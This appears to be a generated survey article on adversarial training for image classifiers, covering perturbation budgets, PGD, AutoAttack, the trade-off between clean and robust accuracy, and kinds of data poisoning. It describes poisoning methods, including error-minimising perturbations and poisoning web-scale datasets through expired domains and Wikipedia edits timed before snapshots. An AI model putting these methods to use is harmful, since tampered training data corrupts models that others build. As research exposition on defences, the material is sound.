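# Adversarial training with large perturbation budgets: clean accuracy and data poisoning

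## Adversarial training, perturbation budgets and poisoned data

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "truck", and a small, deliberate change to a photograph is often enough to make it choose the wrong class. In adversarial training, the defender (whoever trains the model) alters each training example in the most damaging way that a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget, allows, and trains the model to classify the altered example correctly.

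The defender has to set the perturbation budget before training begins. Hou and Liu (2026) point out in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* that defenders rarely know the strength of an attack in advance, and that a model trained at one budget tends to do best against attacks of just that size. Too small a budget leaves the model open to stronger attacks, while a larger one reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training data often come from sources the defender does not control, and someone may have tampered with them. Adversarial training can counter some of this tampering, depending on how the budget compares with the size of the changes. The best budget for accuracy on ordinary inputs may therefore not be the best for accuracy under attack or for limiting the harm from bad data.

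### Measuring a perturbation

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. The classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest. Suppose it correctly assigns an input x to class c. Another input z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a class other than c, z lies within distance ε of x, where ε is the budget, and z is still a valid input (for an image, every pixel value has to stay in its permitted range).

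The definition makes sense only if a change of size ε leaves the true label unchanged. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption explicitly, but it fails for very large budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier can label.

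Most work measures distance with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files commonly store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, follow earlier research in treating changes of this size as imperceptible to people.

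Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can make a larger change in one place by making smaller changes elsewhere. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values each. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2/255. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a budget in one norm is not equivalent to the same number in the other.

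Whether a budget counts as large depends on the data. The benchmark settings in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) are ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3, or more than 76 levels. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 16/255 is twice the conventional ℓ∞ budget.

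### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for model weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \right]$$

Here x is an input with label y, 𝒟 is the distribution of the data, and δ is a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the model is held fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this worst-case loss is small on average. If ε is zero, the objective reduces to ordinary training. If the worst-case loss at some input is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify that input, but the objective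 does not constrain the model's behaviour for perturbations slightly larger than ε.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, whose loss has many separate peaks around each input. Defenders approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss despite its name. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

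PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss, and the algorithm moves every value in that direction by a fixed step α. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. After several rounds, the resulting image is the adversarial example for this training step.

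For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a colour value of 100 is randomly started at 103 and increasing it keeps raising the loss, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there for the remaining steps unless the gradient changes sign.

The weights stay fixed until PGD has finished. The training algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed image, with the true label, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice it does this for a batch of images at once. When the same image comes up again, the model has changed, so PGD starts again from a new random point. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with 7 steps a weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation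 as in ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to argue that training on the perturbed images lowers the full min–max objective. The theorem states that the gradient at an inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem, but it requires a continuously differentiable loss and a true maximum. Common network components violate the first condition and PGD does not guarantee the second, so the case for the method on real networks depends on experiments, in which the adversarial loss does fall during training.

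The recipe has changed little since then. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 10 steps of 2/255 as a common setting for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and steps of 32/255 for an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. With an ℓ2 budget, each step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

### Three budgets, often one letter

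The ε in the objective above is the training budget, the largest perturbation the defender allows for in adversarial training. The test-time budget is the largest change an attacker makes to an input to the finished model. The poison budget is the largest change an attacker makes to each poisoned training example before the defender receives it. The defender chooses the training budget but can only guess at the other two.

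Papers often write ε for all three. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao and colleagues) uses ε for both the poisoner's limit and the radius of adversarial training. The later *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses ε for the attacker's budget and the conventional defence budget, and expresses larger defence budgets as multiples of ε. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by writing ε_adv for the training budget and ε_poi for the poison budget.

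The distinction matters because the perturbations have different centres. The defender never sees the clean version of a poisoned image, so adversarial training searches around the poisoned version. If a poisoner has moved a colour value from 100 to 108, a training budget of 8 levels covers 100 to 116, which just reaches the original value. A budget of 4 covers only 104 to 112, so the search misses the original value.

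### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated budget. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls this adversarial accuracy and defines it as the number of correctly classified inputs that the attack cannot break, divided by the total number of test inputs. An input that the model misclassifies before the attack counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A robust accuracy figure means little without its norm and test-time budget, because the same model's figure changes with the budget.

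Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measurement is only an upper limit on the true figure. Croce and Hein trace two common failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a poor point, and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 leaves its decisions unchanged, but the probability of its chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model appears robust only because its gradient is hidden.

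Their remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. This version tries several wrong classes in turn as targets.
- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
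- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. These results show why researchers wanted a common test whose settings the inventors of a defence could not tune. Bunzel describes the suite as widely accepted, though its designers call it a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that earlier evaluation guidelines also call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs against the particular defence.

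### Kinds of data poisoning

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) defines data poisoning as tampering with training data to manipulate how the model behaves once it is in use. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker wants the model to do.

Availability poisoning changes training data so that the trained model has low clean accuracy overall, usually by altering images slightly while keeping their correct labels. The poisoned data are also called unlearnable examples, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists other names, including delusive attacks and generalization attacks.

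Stability attacks, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2022, aim to lower an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy when someone perturbs its inputs at test time.

A model with a backdoor outputs the attacker's chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears, such as a small patch or a faint picture blended over the whole image, and behaves normally on other inputs. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

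Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify inputs the attacker chose in advance. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one person's pronunciation of a certain digit. The attacker needs no trigger and does not have to modify the chosen input at test time.

Many availability poisons and stability attacks are made with PGD, which adversarial training also uses. The poisoner runs PGD on each training image, within the poison budget, against a model of their own called the crafting model. Raising the loss produces an error-maximising perturbation, which pushes the image's features away from its true label. Lowering the loss produces an error-minimising perturbation, which makes the image look more typical of its label than it is. Tao and colleagues call this second kind hypocritical. Huang and colleagues alternate between perturbing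 the images and briefly training the crafting model, with both steps lowering the same loss. Their idea is that an image whose loss is already near zero gives the victim's model almost nothing to learn from.

Perturbation budgets describe backdoor attacks less well. A patch trigger can completely change a few pixels, which is a very large perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm even though most of the image is untouched. Some backdoor attackers also relabel the images they alter (the dirty-label setting), while others alter only images that already belong to the target class (the clean-label setting).

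### How much of the data an attacker can change

Research on availability poisoning and stability attacks mostly assumes that the attacker can alter every training example. This is realistic when the attacker owns the dataset. Tao and colleagues imagine an organisation that agrees to release internal data for assessment by its peers but first perturbs all of it, so that competitors cannot easily build a robust model from it. Goldblum and colleagues say that social media companies could perturb pictures as users upload them, to keep rivals from training on them. The poisoner is often the sympathetic party in this research. Huang and colleagues even call the data owner the "defender", which makes adversarial training a tool for someone who wants to use the data without permission.

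An individual controls much less of the training data. In Huang and colleagues' scenario, data owners can alter only their own pictures, once, before putting them online, and have no access to the rest of the training set, although some of the experiments alter all of it. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so each participant controls everything on their own device but only a small share of the total data.

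Outsiders can also poison web-scale datasets. Many of these are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that anyone can buy the expired domains on such a list and serve new images from the old addresses. For $60, they could have controlled the images, but not the captions, in 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They also describe editing Wikipedia pages minutes before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator soon reverts it. Such small shares matter mainly for backdoors and targeted poisoning. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks on uncurated data often need to poison only 0.01% of it.

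They add that poisons for uncurated datasets do not have to be stealthy, because no one inspects the examples individually. A poison budget of 8/255 models an attacker who needs the images to look normal, but an attacker who buys an expired domain may not need them to.

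## Why a larger budget lowers clean accuracy

Many properties of an input predict its label only weakly, but a classifier that combines hundreds of them can be very accurate. A small perturbation can reverse each one. Adversarial training therefore produces a model that does not use these weak properties and loses the accuracy they provided. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an artificial dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Tao and colleagues' 2022 work on stability attacks uses a version in which every feature is Gaussian, which makes the arithmetic easier.

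### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature has mean y and the other d have mean ηy, where η is much smaller than 1. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

When d = 300, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the sign of the strong feature matches the label 84.1% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 54.0% of the time. But when a classifier adds up all 300 weak features, much of the noise cancels, and the sign of the sum matches the label 95.8% of the time. Without an attacker, the weak features together therefore predict the label better than the strong one does.

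An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can lower the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 for an input with label +1, so that all 300 point to the wrong class on average. The strong feature's mean falls only from 1 to 0.8. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust because it still predicts the label after any perturbation within the budget, and the weak ones non-robust because such a perturbation can make them point to the wrong class. A feature that is robust at one budget can be non-robust at a larger one.

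### The shrink-and-cut rule

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Let w be the list of weights and μ = (1, η, …, η) the list of means. Multiplying the total by the true label gives a score that is positive when the classifier is right. This score has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attacker does the most damage by moving every feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₁, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. The robust accuracy is

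$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy.

The best weights against a budget ε maximise the fraction. All the means are positive, so negative weights can only hurt, and without them the numerator is the sum of the terms wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). A feature whose mean is below ε makes this sum smaller, so its weight should be zero. For the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to μᵢ − ε. One formula covers both cases:

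$$w_i \propto \max(\mu_i-\epsilon,\ 0)$$

The rule, known in statistics as soft thresholding, moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or sets it to zero if it is already within ε of zero. A larger training budget therefore removes features that are weak but useful on clean data, starting with the weakest. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the same form for the optimal linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack.

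In the example with 300 weak features, training with a budget of 0 gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1. The mean score is 1 + 300 × 0.01 = 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so clean accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. A budget of 0.05 halves the weak weights and barely changes the strong one, which leaves clean accuracy at 97.2%. At 0.1 the weak weights fall to 0 and clean accuracy drops to 84.1%. It stays there for larger budgets below 1, because rescaling the one remaining weight does not change the sign of the score.

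| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack of 0.05 | Attack of 0.1 | Attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 89.0% | 67.4% | 13.6% |
| 0.05 | 97.2% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.1 to just below 1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

An attack of 0.2 lowers the standard classifier's mean score from 4 to −2.2, because its weights add up to 31 and the attack lowers the score by 0.2 for each unit of weight. Its accuracy falls to 13.6%, far below guessing, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature still reaches 78.8%. Against an attack of 0.05, however, that classifier is the least accurate of the three, because it omits the weak features in order to resist a larger attack.

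At a budget of 1, the attacker can move the centre of both classes to zero on every feature. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat guessing against that attack.

Clean accuracy falls so sharply between 0.05 and 0.1 because all the weak features have the same strength. Suppose instead that the data have one feature with mean 1, four with mean 0.5, 25 with mean 0.2 and 100 with mean 0.1. Clean accuracy again starts at 97.7%, but it falls to 95.4% at a training budget of 0.1, 91.9% at 0.2, 89.7% at 0.4 and 84.1% at 0.5. Each increase in the budget shrinks the features' weights, and a group's weights reach zero once the budget equals its mean. Photographs probably contain features of many strengths, which would explain why clean accuracy on real images declines gradually.

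Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in linear classifiers for handwritten digits from MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain level. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Deep networks do not use a fixed list of features, so for them the Gaussian model is an analogy.

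### The case that the cost is inherent

In the Gaussian example, a more flexible model, such as a neural network, would not recover the lost accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that linear classifiers are optimal under attack for two Gaussian classes of this kind.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar limit for their original dataset, in which the strong feature equals the label with probability p and has the wrong sign otherwise. Once the attacker's ℓ∞ budget reaches 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). If p is 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and at most 76% for one with 96%.

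The limit arises because an attacker with a budget of 2η can give a +1 input weak features that look exactly like those of a −1 input. If the strong feature is still +1, the attacked input is indistinguishable from an unmodified −1 input whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such −1 inputs make up 5% of their class. A classifier with a 1% error rate can label at most a fifth of them +1, so it gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Those inputs make up 95% of the attacked class, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

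Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

A classifier's robust error is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it. The TRADES training method penalises the two parts separately. The sum alone does not imply a conflict between them, because a classifier might have low values of both.

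Clean and robust accuracy conflict in a separate example. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because a perturbation of at most ε can move any input into a strip with the other label. The most robust classifier always outputs +1, and it is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. However, the example violates the usual assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged, so it illustrates a budget that is too large for the data and provides little evidence about smaller ones.

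The effect of the budget on clean accuracy also depends on the norm. Dobriban and colleagues prove that an ℓ2 budget does not lower clean accuracy for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spherical noise, as long as the budget is smaller than half the distance between their centres. The worst ℓ2 attack moves each input straight towards the other class. This brings the classes closer together but does not change the direction that separates them, so the best boundary does not move.

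A larger budget again lowers clean accuracy if one class is rarer. In one of their examples, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, each class centre is 1 unit from the midpoint, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the budget is 0.5. By their formula, adversarial training moves the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39 units from the midpoint, past the centre of the rare class. Average clean accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls a lot. Here it falls from 88.8% to 86.3%, while the share of rare-class inputs that the classifier recognises falls from 62% to 35%.

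With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row that hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the classifier with the best clean accuracy.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) exactly solves a related problem, in which the model predicts a number and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. Even with unlimited data and computation, no linear model minimises both the ordinary error and the error under attack. An attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, so shorter weight vectors are safer. The best compromise multiplies all the true weights by the same factor below 1, which makes the predictions systematically too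 small. This result does not carry over directly to classification, where the class depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, and shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves that sign unchanged. This is consistent with balanced classes losing no clean accuracy under ℓ2.

### Limited data, limited models or the wrong definition

These proofs concern classes that overlap or that an attacker can make overlap. If inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier could avoid mistakes both on clean inputs and under attacks of size r or less by assigning every point to the class of the nearest possible input. An attacked input would still be closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classifiers whose outputs change slowly around each input can be both accurate and robust.

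Gaussian classes have no such gap between them, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Which set applies to real images depends on which kind of data they resemble. Even for separated classes, the argument shows only that a good classifier exists, and adversarial training may not find it. The guarantee also no longer holds once the budget exceeds half the gap, so it is least likely to cover large budgets.

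The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with few examples can raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbed images act as extra training data. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues prove that in linear regression, adversarial training lowers the ordinary error when the model has more parameters than training examples and raises it when examples are plentiful.

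Raghunathan and colleagues found that additional unlabelled data reduced the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in some cases, which suggests that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from having too little data. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows that more data can widen the gap between robust and standard linear models. Whether extra data help seems to depend on the distribution and on how the training method uses them.

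With finite data, a larger budget also makes borderline training examples harder to fit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* for a simple linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Suppose two correctly classified examples have scores of 1 and 4, and an attack lowers each score by 1. The probability of the wrong class rises from 27% to 50% for the first example, but only from 2% to 5% for the second.

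Lee and colleagues then compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images in CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 levels. As the budget grew, errors increased markedly on the hard images but changed little on the easy ones. Late in adversarial training, the network began to fit the hard images, and robust accuracy on test images started to fall. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the hard images. Their evidence mainly concerns robust accuracy, so it does not show how much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from memorisation.

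Nakkiran blames models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise Nakkiran's result for linear classifiers on a particular problem:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

If the clean error is close to zero, the robust error has to be close to 1. Nakkiran argues that a robust and accurate classifier can require a more complicated boundary than a linear model can produce. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as another result about linear classifiers. A more complex classifier can therefore avoid the loss of clean accuracy on some datasets but not on others.

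Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, question the objective of adversarial training, which compares the model's output at a perturbed input with the true label probabilities at the original input. This favours a model whose output stays constant for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true probabilities change. If they do change, a model that reproduced them everywhere would not minimise the objective.

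Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the model's output at each perturbed input with the true probabilities at that same input, so a perfectly accurate model also has the lowest possible robust error. Pang and colleagues tested both objectives on a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 training examples. A small network trained on the usual objective learned an overly smooth curve, while one trained on SCORE nearly matched the true probabilities.

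They prove that, when errors are measured as distances, the two objectives differ by at most the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. This bound never shrinks as the budget grows, so the definition matters most at large budgets. The true probabilities are unknown for real images, so the researchers cannot minimise SCORE directly. Instead, they keep the usual comparison and replace its error measure with squared error.

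SCORE removes the conflict partly by counting fewer answers as mistakes. In the Gaussian example, an attacker can make a +1 input look more like a −1 input, and SCORE then treats −1 as the right answer. A defender who needs the original label would still count −1 as an error.

### How far the decision boundary can move

Morris and colleagues (October 2026) study how much adversarial training changes a classifier that can draw any boundary. They compare the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point and so has the highest possible clean accuracy, with a classifier that minimises the error under attack at budget ε. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class, and call this geometric accuracy. It is the furthest that any point in either region lies from the other region, within a bounded part of the input space.

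The boundary that minimizes error under attack is provably within Cε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within C√ε if it has corners, where C does not depend on the budget ε. Inputs within ε of a boundary are open to attack, so the error under attack is roughly the ordinary error plus ε times the boundary's length. Cutting off a corner shortens the boundary but adds ordinary error. For a cut of size r, the reduction from the shorter length is proportional to εr and the added ordinary error is proportional to r³, so the two balance when r is proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners to cut, and the best boundary moves by an amount proportional to ε.

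A small shift reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. Under the theorem's assumptions, the extra clean error in the bounded region grows at most with the square of the shift. This error is therefore at most proportional to ε² for a smooth boundary and to ε for one with corners.

The theorem requires two classes with continuous probability densities. The difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the classes. The result holds for any norm, although the norm affects which shapes count as smooth.

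The Gaussian example meets these conditions, yet its clean accuracy falls by more than 13 percentage points by the time the budget reaches 0.1. The loss can be this large because C depends on the data and, for smooth boundaries, typically grows in proportion to the number of features. The theorem does not cover the original dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because that dataset's strong feature takes only two values and so has no density.

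The theorem is also uninformative for large budgets. The main argument works only for budgets below a threshold that shrinks as the number of features grows. To extend the bound to all budgets up to 1, the proof sets C so large that the permitted shift is at least as wide as the whole region under study.

Morris and colleagues have shown that the loss of clean accuracy becomes small at sufficiently small budgets. The version of their result for finite training sets requires roughly (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples for boundaries with corners and slightly more than (1/ε)^(2d) for smooth ones, where ε is the budget and d is the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255, both numbers have thousands of digits. A defender cannot use these bounds to work out how much clean accuracy an image classifier loses at 8/255 or 16/255.

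## Clean accuracy measured at larger budgets, and ways to lower the cost

Only experiments can show how much clean accuracy an image classifier loses at a given budget. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They compared four methods of fast adversarial training, which perturb each image with a single gradient step instead of running PGD for 7 or 10 steps. Their results at 8/255 match those they report separately for PreActResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, so that is apparently the network they used. They attacked each trained network with 10 steps of PGD, evidently at its training budget. Each cell below gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

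| Budget | N-FGSM | SORA | MultiGrad | ATAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% / 66.4% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 87.6% / 66.5% | 90.6% / 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% / 48.7% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 80.6% / 48.2% | 87.3% / 41.9% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% / 37.5% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 86.9% / 12.1% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% / 29.2% | 67.7% / 27.1% | 74.9% / 0.0% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

(MultiGrad's robust accuracy at 8/255 comes from the separate results, because the sweep appears to list its AutoAttack score there by mistake.)

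Without adversarial training, the same network has a clean accuracy of 92.9%. Training with N-FGSM lowers this by 5.5 points at a budget of 4/255, and by another 8 to 10 points for each additional 4/255. Each row uses a stronger attack than the row above, so the drop in robust accuracy down each column does not show that a larger training budget makes a network less robust.

High clean accuracy at a large budget can mean that training has failed. At 16/255, ATAS and MultiGrad have the highest clean accuracies but almost no robustness. At 12/255, ATAS had already lost most of its robustness, and its results varied widely between runs.

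Models trained with multi-step attacks also become much less accurate on clean images as the perturbation budget grows. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that the clean accuracy of standard PGD training fell from 81.1% at 8/255 to 64.9% at 16/255.

The stated budget does not fully determine how much clean accuracy a model loses. At 16/255, SORA has 6.5 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM and only 2.1 points less robust accuracy. Neither method clips its training perturbations to the stated budget. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the budget and then takes a step equal to the budget, so at a nominal 16/255 it can change a colour value by up to 48 levels. SORA adds noise within the budget and then moves each colour value by a random amount, capped at twice the budget.

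Teymourian and colleagues varied this cap on CIFAR-10 while keeping the stated budget at 8/255. With a cap of 1.5 times the budget, clean accuracy was 84.0% and robust accuracy was 45.7%. These figures were 79.8% and 48.7% with a cap of 2 times the budget, and 75.9% and 49.4% with a cap of 2.5 times. Raising the cap from 2 to 2.5 times the budget therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy by less than 1 point.

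### Perturbations that change what people see

At large budgets, some perturbations change the true label. Addepalli and colleagues show a photograph of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack of 16/255. Adversarial training still requires the network to classify the image as a frog. The network then has to disregard some features that identify real deer, which lowers its clean accuracy.

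They call a person who labels the perturbed image an "oracle". On CIFAR-10, they treat perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible and find that perturbations of 32/255 often change the oracle's answer. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged and others have partly turned into another class. Protection at 16/255 therefore involves conflicting demands, because the network should ignore perturbations that preserve the label while still responding to those that change it.

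How a perturbation looks depends on which network the attacker used to make it. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. An attack on an ordinary classifier changes the weak features, which people barely notice, while an attack on a robust classifier has to change the strong feature, which people also use to classify the image. Since adversarial training attacks the network it is training, it probably produces more images whose true label has changed as the network becomes more robust.

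The budget that changes an image's true class also varies between images. In examples from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Addepalli and colleagues observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. They put the largest imperceptible budget for SVHN at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure. Teymourian and colleagues used 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true class. A budget that is harmless for some images in a dataset can therefore be too large for others.

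Perturbations of 8/255 may change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to classify attacked images with which AutoAttack had fooled their most robust network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label is no longer right for about 10% of attacked images. A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would therefore score only about 90% on the standard benchmark. The estimate applies to attacks on a very robust network, and earlier work they cite found that such attacks fool people more easily. The share of changed labels is presumably higher at 16/255.

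### When training collapses or stalls

Fast adversarial training is popular because it takes relatively little compute. A single-step method needs two forward and two backward passes per batch of images, while 10-step PGD needs eleven of each. The simplest version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

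Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero within a few passes through the data, sometimes within one, while accuracy against FGSM rises. Teymourian and colleagues describe a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 that classified 91% of test images correctly after an FGSM attack of 5/255 but only 38% after a smaller one of 3/255. After PGD attacks of either size, its accuracy was below 1%.

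Teymourian and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM always perturbs the image by the same distance, so the network can lower its training loss by correcting its predictions only near that distance. The decision boundary bends around both the original image and the FGSM example, leaving a misclassified region between them. PGD takes smaller steps and finds this region. They call the effect epsilon overfitting because the network has adapted to one perturbation size.

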